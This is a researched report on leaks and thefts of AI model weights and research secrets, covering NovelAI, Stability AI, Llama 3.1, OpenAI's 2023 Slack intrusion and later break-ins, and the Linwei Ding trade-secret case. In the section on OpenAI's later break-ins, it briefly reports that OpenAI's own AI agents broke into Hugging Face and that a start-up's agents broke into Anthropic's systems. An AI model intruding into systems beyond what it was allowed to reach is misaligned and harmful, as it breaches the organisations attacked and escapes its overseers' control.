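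A third notice is public in full. GitHub (2022) recorded it on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the breach. Anlatan complained that one user's repository contained a copy of its server software, called hydra, and links to download the leaked material. It wrote that this was the second time it had caught the user distributing its model and code. The notice also listed 23 forks, several with "NovelAI" and "4chan" in their names. GitHub first contacted the owners of some or all of the repositories to let them make changes. As with Meta's notice against *llama-dl* a few months later, the complaint was partly about links, and removing them did not affect the copies people already had.

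The poster who reproduced the notices to Google was trying to prove that a popular image model called Anything V3 was an illegal derivative of NovelAI's model. The notices do not mention Anything V3, and other users dismissed the post as spam. One also asked whether NovelAI had itself taken artists' work to train its model. The company had said that it trained on images from Danbooru, a site where users repost other people's art, so its copyright claims won little sympathy.

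NovelAI had built its generator from an open-weight model, so only its changes to that model were worth keeping secret. Within days of the breach, it published a technical overview of the main ones. One change involved the text encoder, which turns a user's text into numbers. NovelAI used the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last, as Google researchers had done in their Imagen model. The company may have planned the post before the breach, but either way it made those methods public and took credit for them.

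The leaked files revealed details NovelAI had not published. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous guide on Rentry, says the leaked data indicated that NovelAI had filtered artists' names out of the labels on its training images. The guide, written roughly two years after the breach, refers to the leaked model as one its readers already know, so the notices had evidently not made it disappear.

Anlatan stayed in business. In March 2023 it was among the first companies to get Nvidia's H100 chips through the cloud provider CoreWeave, and that November it released a third version of its image model, with higher resolution and a newer architecture. Subscribers who wanted the newest model without running it themselves had reason to stay. It is unknown how many potential customers used the free copy instead.

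### Stability AI, 2022 and 2023

Models from Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, twice reached the public ahead of schedule. In August 2022 the company gave the weights of the first Stable Diffusion to researchers before everyone else. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, reports that the model leaked on 4chan before its release and that users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. It dates the incident to 17 August. Stability AI officially released the model on 22 August, and Willison's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022) described it that day as completely open source. The leak therefore made this misuse possible about five days earlier than the official files would have.

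Stability AI used a similar arrangement for SDXL 0.9, a larger image model that it announced in June 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Copies were circulating among hobbyists by early July, about two weeks after the announcement. As with the first LLaMA, the most likely source was an approved recipient. The company kept to its plan and published the finished version, SDXL 1.0, on 26 July.

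Stability AI was about to give the model away, so an early copy had little commercial value. The leak mainly harmed the company's testing. A research release is supposed to let a limited group find faults before the public gets the model, but after the leak anyone could use the unfinished version. The leak did not deter other companies from using the finished model, and NovelAI based the third version of its generator on SDXL.

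### Llama 3.1, July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was the most capable model whose weights Meta had published at the time. A torrent of that version was already circulating on 22 July. The timing suggests that someone found or had access to a copy that Meta or a partner had stored for the launch, but this is unconfirmed.

The file was far larger than those in the other cases. At two bytes per parameter, its 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB, nearly 17 times the size of the largest miqu file. Downloading it over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take 18 hours, so many people who started when the torrent appeared would have finished only a few hours before the official release, if at all. Hardly any could have run the model on their own machines, because it needs more than 200 GB of memory even at 4 bits per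 parameter.

Meta went ahead with the release the next day. The leak probably didn't hurt its business, since it had already announced that it would give the model away. A similar leak would matter far more to a developer that meant to keep its model closed, and such a developer also has to put copies on many servers, sometimes including a partner's, before a launch.

### Four routes out

The developer's options after a leak depend a good deal on who let the files go.

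| Case | Route | Time from access to public copy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Intruder in a code repository | Unknown; public notice came 3 days after launch | Takedown notices |
| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Probably an approved tester | About two weeks | Open release of the finished model |
| miqu, 2024 | Customer's employee | Under four months | Request for attribution |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Probably pre-release storage | Unknown; one day before release | Release on schedule |

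A customer has signed a contract and has a business relationship to lose, so the developer can hold it responsible once it knows which copy leaked. Mistral had few early customers, which made this easier, and it could have refused to give the one responsible any more models. Approved testers have also accepted terms, but there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each with little to lose. Marking each copy individually would help most with testers, but it would also take the most work, because the developer would have to produce and store a separate version for every person.

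Contracts and watermarks are little help against an intruder. The developer may not know whom to sue, and the stolen file carries either the developer's own mark or none, so it doesn't identify the thief. Only access controls and monitoring could have protected NovelAI. The same measures apply to files stored for a launch, which one wrong permission setting may expose.

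## The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging

In early 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from staff conversations. The public did not learn of it until 4 July 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two people who knew about the incident. Both spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive.

### What the intruder reached

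The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* is a reprint of the Times article. According to the two sources, the intruder got into an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology and took details about the design of its AI systems. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the article, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. It has since confirmed the intrusion. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that the intruder took details about GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat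 service.

Both statements can be true. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. If employees discussed GPT-4's design in channels open to all staff, an intruder could have read those discussions without special access. OpenAI's statement describes which channels were exposed but not how sensitive their contents were.

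Nobody has said publicly how the intruder got in. A single stolen employee login would fit OpenAI's description, but so would a flaw in software connected to Slack. How much the intruder read is also unknown, since "details" could mean a few messages or a long archive. There is no public evidence of whether the intruder passed anything on. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, but the article in The Star does not give their reasons. OpenAI did not go to law enforcement, so there is no indictment or trial record that might answer these questions.

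### Why research discussions are worth taking

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it declined to publish the model's size, architecture or training method. Staff conversations about the model could have given a competitor some of that information.

Conversations can also contain information that finished code does not, such as which alternatives a team tried, why it dropped them and what it plans to do next. If researchers test 20 changes to a training recipe and two of them help, a rival who learns which two worked can skip the other 18 experiments, each of which may need a lot of computing power. Messages also show who works on what, which is useful to anyone who wants to recruit those people or break in again.

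Still, messages are fragmentary and often refer to code or results that an outsider cannot see. A private individual could have done little with details about GPT-4, as with other algorithmic insights, except pass them to a developer able to train large models.

AI companies' internal discussions are hard to protect because of how the companies work. Many of their researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work openly, and NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Search tools and broad channels that help a researcher find a colleague's result are just as useful to an intruder using that researcher's account. The volume of internal material used to offer some protection, since a person would need a long time to make sense of years of it, but AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out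 tasks on their own) can now do much of that reading.

### The decision to keep quiet

Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in OpenAI's San Francisco offices in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI because, according to the Times's sources, the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and the executives did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

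The first reason fits the disclosure law of the time, which mainly protected personal data. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, requires companies to notify residents when someone acquires certain unencrypted personal information about them, such as a name together with a social security number. This does not include details about a model's design. If the messages included such personal information about employees, OpenAI might have had to notify those employees, but not to announce that it had lost research. US law also did not generally require companies to report the theft of their own trade secrets to the police.

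Since then, lawmakers and regulators have added duties for listed companies and for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Applies from | What companies must report | Would the 2023 intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California data breach law | Before 2023 | Theft of certain personal information, to the people affected | Only if the messages held such information |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | December 2023 | Material cybersecurity incidents at listed companies, to investors | No, because OpenAI was a private company |
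| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, to regulators | Doubtful |
| California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency services office | Almost certainly not |

California's 2026 law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. The theft of research discussions falls well outside that definition. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer to covering it. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. Theft of weights is the obvious example. A lawyer could argue that stolen messages about a model's design also count, though the connection is weaker. In both systems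 the report goes to officials, so even a reportable theft could stay out of the news.

OpenAI's silence therefore appears to have been lawful in 2023, and a similar intrusion in 2026 might still not require a public announcement. But the absence of customer data in the breach is weak evidence that the company lost little, because a developer's most valuable secrets may have nothing to do with its customers.

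The second reason is harder to judge. In mid-2024 there was little evidence that the models of the time were dangerous in the wrong hands. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not cause great harm if someone stole it, although it might speed up a malicious user's work later. This supports the executives' view of the models' abilities, but a foreign rival might still use stolen methods to catch up with American developers. That risk depended on who the intruder was and whom they knew, and OpenAI gave up its best chance of checking its belief about the intruder by not involving the FBI.

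On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room where staff often discussed confidential research and product plans. This time, the company contacted the FBI. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

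According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations, and security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended. NDTV reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but its statement does not cover recorded conversations.

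### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

In 2023, some OpenAI employees thought the company was not taking security seriously enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", three people told Reuters. He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

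The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board after the breach, but by his own account he had written it a few weeks before the breach. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had called OpenAI's protection of weights and key algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient" against foreign actors. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

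The directors had learned of the intrusion from the executives. In his memo to them, Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI remained exposed to much more capable attackers. He said the board then "hassled leadership about security", that leadership was very unhappy with him, and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. NDTV quoted him as saying that the immediate cause was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that asking outsiders for feedback this way was normal at the company. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything the human brain can do) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He claimed the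 company told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of just warning him again.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, "and this did not lead to his separation". She added that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a third version from the news site The Information, in which OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking information to journalists, though Aschenbrenner mentioned only researchers.

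The memo's existence is well supported, since several people described it to Reuters and OpenAI acknowledged that Aschenbrenner had raised concerns. The reason for his dismissal is still disputed. He had firsthand knowledge but also a grievance, and OpenAI had its reputation to protect. Neither side has published the formal warning or a dismissal letter. His account also suggests other possible reasons for the dismissal. He said a lawyer had asked about his team's loyalty to the company, and he was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for chief executive Sam Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023.

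His concern about foreign infiltration was also difficult to act on. Under federal and California law, OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed the best minds available, even though this carried some risk. The remaining option was to limit what each employee, or anyone using an employee's account, could see.

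### Security changes and later break-ins

Knight said that OpenAI had started investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT. The company took some visible steps after the intrusion, although it has not said that the intrusion prompted them. In April 2023, the month executives told staff about the intrusion, it launched a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. In 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, and Dane Stuckey became its chief information security officer. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes using its own AI to detect and respond to attacks. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that the company also raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000.

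OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive research and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources confirmed the new restrictions. But current and former staff described years of complaints to management, some from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some staff thought leaders cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

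Two break-ins in 2026 reached OpenAI's source code repositories. There is no evidence that anyone stole a substantial amount of code or research in either one.

The first came through TanStack, a collection of free software components that many programmers use. Attackers had put malware into some of its packages, which infected two OpenAI employees' computers and reached some of the internal repositories those employees could use. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material, such as passwords and digital keys, but no code. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI was already introducing controls that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two computers did not have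 them yet. The company hired an outside forensic firm for the investigation, but the public account is OpenAI's own.

In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI through its public discussion forum. The forum's software, made by Discourse, had a flaw in how it handled certain image files. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day it had succeeded, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report.

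The attack gave them control of the forum's server, where they found sign-in tokens, strings of characters that keep a user logged in. These tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees whose accounts were connected to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers could then use ChatGPT to read files in a repository called Monorepo. They submitted a harmless pull request as proof and reported the flaws. OpenAI says it found only "limited reads" of information about private repositories and code changes. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers received $6,500 and say they neither studied nor downloaded the source code.

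How much a hostile intruder could have gained this way depends on what Monorepo contains. People familiar with it told the Journal that it held many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not model weights. OpenAI told Reuters that Monorepo does not contain all the company's code or the critical details of its models, and that much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Even on OpenAI's account, an employee with access to Monorepo could apparently see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The researchers used that broad access after taking over an account, and an intruder in 2023 could have benefited similarly from the company-wide Slack channels.

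OpenAI responded with a larger overhaul, partly because its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and that they had found and fixed several serious problems. He wrote in his blog post *The Defender's Window* that AI now sorts almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, while other models look for ways into the company's systems. He also described a policy of giving people and programs no more access than they need. Of these changes, this would do the most to limit what an intruder could read through a single account, but he did not say how far OpenAI had applied it to staff conversations.

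In early November OpenAI announced more security work, this time with Cathedral Systems, a start-up whose AI agents had recently broken into Anthropic's business systems and read its Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. OpenAI also raised its bounties for exceptional findings to as much as $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*.

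## Google's AI chip and data-centre secrets: the case of Linwei Ding

Google called in the FBI within days of discovering that Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, had copied confidential documents about the computers it uses to train its models. At trial, prosecutors put dates, file counts and private messages on the public record. Ding now stands convicted of trade secret theft but not of economic espionage, and both sides are appealing. By contrast, the public knows little about what the intruder read in OpenAI's 2023 intrusion, because OpenAI did not report it to law enforcement.

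### What Ding worked on

Ding was born in China and moved to California at 23. He took a master's degree and worked for the chip-industry companies Marvell Semiconductor and Cadence Design Systems before joining Google in May 2019, according to The Wire China (2026), a magazine that covered the trial from the courtroom. At Google he wrote software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) handle AI work efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to documents about the company's data centres, including some that Google restricted to staff who needed them for their work.

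Many of these documents concerned clustering. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so a cluster's speed depends on the connections between the chips and the software that assigns the work, as well as on the chips themselves. Google designed much of this hardware and software in-house, including its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

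In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories.

| Category | What the documents covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for the TPU's four main components: the main processor, a unit for calculations on mostly empty data, the memory interface and the links to other chips |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems |
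| 3 | Design of the software that runs each TPU, lets TPUs communicate and divides work among groups of them |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems |
| 5 | Design of the software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among groups of them |
| 6 | Specifications for a chip component that moves data quickly across large networks, part of Google's custom network card (the SmartNIC) |
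| 7 | Design of the networking software that runs on that card |

Of the seven categories, 4 and 5 would have helped Ding most, because his plans in China involved clusters of Nvidia GPUs. The inner workings of the TPU matter mainly to somebody designing a chip. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he also meant to help state-controlled organisations in China build an AI supercomputer and develop custom chips.

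### How he copied the documents

From his first day at Google, Ding kept notes in the Notes application on his company MacBook. Some were personal, such as a summary of a self-help book. For work, he pasted in text or screenshots from Moma, Google's confidential intranet.

On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 of the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account. He did the same in June and July. The Wire China reports that by then he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 individual trade secrets that prosecutors later identified. He continued uploading files until 2 May 2023.

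Google had software that monitored data transfers out of its network, and prosecutors believe that copying material into Notes first helped Ding avoid it. Such software typically recognises a confidential file by its label, its name or a match with a known document. A PDF made from a note is a new file without the original's label. Ding's uploads also included 4,374 screenshots, which are harder to detect because the software has to extract text from an image. Using Google's own storage service may also have helped him, since traffic to it from a Google laptop would look fairly ordinary.

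Google logged employees' transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and many of the files Ding uploaded had names that matched internal codenames for Google's most advanced chips. Google could have found this evidence in its records from the first day, but it did not look for 19 months.

### Two companies in China

Ding was looking for work in China when he first exchanged messages with a recruiter there in August 2020. By early 2022, the recruiter had put him in touch with six companies. One rejected him because he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another pointed out that Google builds most of its systems itself, so its engineers may not adapt well elsewhere.

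In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data-security start-up. In June Yuan offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding did not tell Google about the job. Potential investors later heard that he owned 20 per cent of the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

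That August, Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Moma and invited him to tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding said he would rather wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. At the later trial, the prosecution could use this answer to show that Ding knew he was not free to share the documents, while the defence could point out that it roughly states the rule that lets engineers take their skills to a new employer.

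Ding stayed in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 while still working for Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this period, and he and Yuan drew up a plan to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They tried to raise $5 million to $8 million, but IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures all declined to invest in April 2023. Ding then left Rongshu and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to a data centre's machines.

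On 30 May 2023 Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that gives startups training and a first investment. Prosecutors presented evidence that he cheated in his application. He named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address that, according to prosecutors, he had created himself. An intern at MiraclePlus wrote to that address to arrange a phone call, and the day after the reply, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place. He also sent a video in which, prosecutors said, he presented Google's technology as his own product.

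MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 24 November 2023, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. On one slide, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform of tens of thousands of chips and adapt it to conditions in China. Another listed potential customers, including the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank under China's industry ministry.

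### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees. Google's security staff noticed the upload and suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, an investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in Beijing. The room was dark, and Fuller later told the jury he had the impression that Ding was not in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. He signed an affidavit stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from Google. He did not mention the previous year's uploads, and Fuller closed the case.

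On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the building's entrance, making it appear that he was at work. The colleague later told Google that Ding had occasionally asked for this while he was travelling. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the colleague as an intern. The scans were useful because Google required staff to report remote work abroad and automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to China. Google also had an alarm for accounts that logged in from one place while the owner's badge was in another. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment why the alarm had failed to expose him.

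On 14 December, Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December. Less than two weeks before resigning, he had downloaded the stolen documents from his personal cloud account to his own computer, so he made this copy after swearing that he had deleted everything.

On 29 December, Google received a tip about his presentation in Beijing. The company suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, which revealed the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed the colleague with Ding's badge. Google collected his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. On 6 January, the day before his flight, FBI agents broke down his door and seized his electronic devices. The following week they searched his cloud account and found the documents still there.

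Google's monitoring had caught 66 files and missed more than a thousand. The interview on 8 December was probably the weaker point. Fuller, the investigator, already had a reason to suspect Ding and logs that could confirm it, but he relied on a statement Ding signed. If he had searched Ding's earlier transfers that day, he would have found the other files three weeks sooner, before Ding made a copy on his own computer.

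### Counting what he took

Press reports give figures for the theft ranging from 500 files to 14,000 pages. These figures are compatible because they count different things or come from different stages of the case. The trial figures come from The Wire China and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
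| Over 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first cloud account, as prosecutors stated in March 2024 |
| Over 1,000 files | The same account, as prosecutors stated in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents | Everything that Ding moved to that account, according to the government after the trial |
| About 14,000 pages | The total length of those documents |
| 2,425 pages (often "over 2,000") | The pages that, according to prosecutors, contained trade secrets |
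| 105 trade secrets | The individual secrets that prosecutors identified |
| 66 files | The separate uploads of December 2023 |

Prosecutors did not explain why the number of files they cited doubled between the two indictments. Both figures were minimums, and investigators had presumably reviewed more of the account by 2025.

The documents averaged about 11 pages, and only about one page in six contained an alleged trade secret. The other pages may well have been confidential. An employer can forbid staff to take any internal document, but the crime covers only those that meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

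### From indictment to verdict

A grand jury charged Ding on 5 March 2024, and agents arrested him the next day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of trade secret theft, covering two generations of the TPU (versions 4 and 6), Google's GPU systems, and the cluster management system. On 4 February 2025 a grand jury replaced it with a 14-count indictment, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. The cluster management system, which most resembled Zhisuan's planned product, no longer had its own count, although categories 3 and 5 included software that divides work among chips.

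Ding asked Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco who handled the case, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News reported that he found the statute did not require a foreign government's involvement, even though its title contains the word "espionage". He thought the evidence of Zhisuan's interest in state-linked customers was enough for a trial. But according to the business news site PYMNTS, he wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding intended to benefit China, rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity China offered.

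Ding pleaded not guilty to every charge, though some press accounts wrongly say he pleaded guilty. His jury trial in January 2026 lasted 11 days. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. On 29 January, after three hours of deliberation, they found him guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on charges of economic espionage involving AI.

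### The defence and the government's reply

Ding's lawyers admitted that he had taken notes and started a company in China, but denied that the two were connected. "You can be a bad employee. That is not a crime," his lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury. The defence said he had copied the material to help him remember what he had worked on, as he had done since 2019, and that preparing one's own company before leaving a large employer was common in Silicon Valley.

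The argument has some force. Google's employment agreement forbade Ding to keep confidential documents or do outside work related to its business, and he plainly broke it. The usual remedy for a broken contract is dismissal or a lawsuit. If copying internal documents and lying about a second job were enough for a conviction, companies could in effect write criminal law through their staff rules. The defence therefore insisted that prosecutors prove the other elements of the crime. Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, argued in his closing statement that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

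Casey Boome, for the government, agreed that Ding was free to leave Google, start a company in China and even want to help China succeed. In her view, he became a criminal when he took someone else's technology to build a business on it. The law supports her on Fondo's second point, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is a crime even if the thief never uses it.

To argue that the documents were trade secrets, prosecutors could point to Google's precautions: guards and cameras, badge readers, two-step logins, monitoring of transfers, and limiting access to the relevant documents to staff whose work required it. These measures could be reasonable even though Google failed to notice the theft for 19 months.

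The explanation that Ding was taking notes accounts for his copying into the Notes application, but it does not fit the rest of the evidence very well. An employee who wants to remember his work has little reason to move 1,255 documents to a private account over a year, or to download them again after swearing that he had deleted them. The badge scans and the invented reference are more ambiguous. They show that Ding hid a second job and lied to get into a start-up programme, but he might have done both without stealing any documents.

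On 29 June, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of the theft counts or order a new trial, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he had rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, according to Eslinger's *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (2026).

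### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

The espionage counts failed mainly because of timing. Prosecutors had charged Ding with a theft between June 2022 and April 2023, so to prove espionage they had to show that during that period he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew the theft would benefit it.

Almost all their evidence about the government came later. Ding met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, in November 2023, and reported that it was willing to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if MiraclePlus's founder also took part. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. That month he also circulated a presentation quoting national AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai "talent programme", one of the schemes through which Chinese authorities offer money and facilities to people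 with skills gained abroad. He wrote in it that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April 2023 from what he did that autumn. Boome replied that a jury could reasonably conclude that Ding had come up with the whole plan as early as May 2022. Prosecutors also pointed to Ding's download in December 2023, when he was certainly seeking state-linked customers. Assistant US attorney Molly Priedeman said the uploads and the download were different ways of committing the same crime.

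Chhabria disagreed. He reasoned that the theft was complete once Ding had uploaded the documents, and he doubted that copying them again eight months later could be part of the same offence. He also noted that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed this at the trial with a few sentences. The omission matters because a defendant has a right to answer the accusation the jury is considering.

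On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government, or that Ding had meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, the judge found, Ding had come to intend "to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes the judge as saying this was a rare trial in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime.

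Ding's poor performance as an entrepreneur also helped his defence. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that both timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

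Under the ruling, prosecutors could still charge someone who steals AI secrets in order to sell to a foreign state. Chhabria had accepted before the trial that an intention to serve state-linked customers could support the charge. A thief who found such a customer before copying the files would have a much weaker defence than Ding.

### Sentence and appeals

Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison on the remaining seven counts, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. They cited the complexity of the theft, Ding's efforts to hide it and the need to deter others in Silicon Valley. The probation office recommended no more than six months. The defence asked for three months of home confinement and pointed out that Ding had no criminal record.

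Much of the disagreement was about financial loss, because federal guidelines base the recommended sentence for theft largely on the loss the thief caused or intended. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended one, which would put the recommended range at zero to six months. They cited the judge's finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and had seemed unable to get his company going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

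On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay Google more than $198,000 in restitution and fined him $2,500. Ding had 90 days to report to prison. Immigration law could explain why the sentence was a day short of a year. Ding is a Chinese citizen who became a permanent US resident in 2021, and under US law a prison term of a year or more for a theft offence can make it very hard for a foreign national to avoid deportation.

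The judge called Ding's conduct "a systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and thought a sentence without prison would be hard to accept. Twelve days earlier, he had used the words "disorganized and feeble". The two descriptions may fit different parts of the case, as Ding copied the documents methodically but had little success in using them. Ding apologised at the hearing and said he was afraid of being separated from his son.

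Both sides have appealed. By 20 October the Justice Department was appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported a day earlier that Ding was appealing his conviction. Neither appeal had been decided by then.

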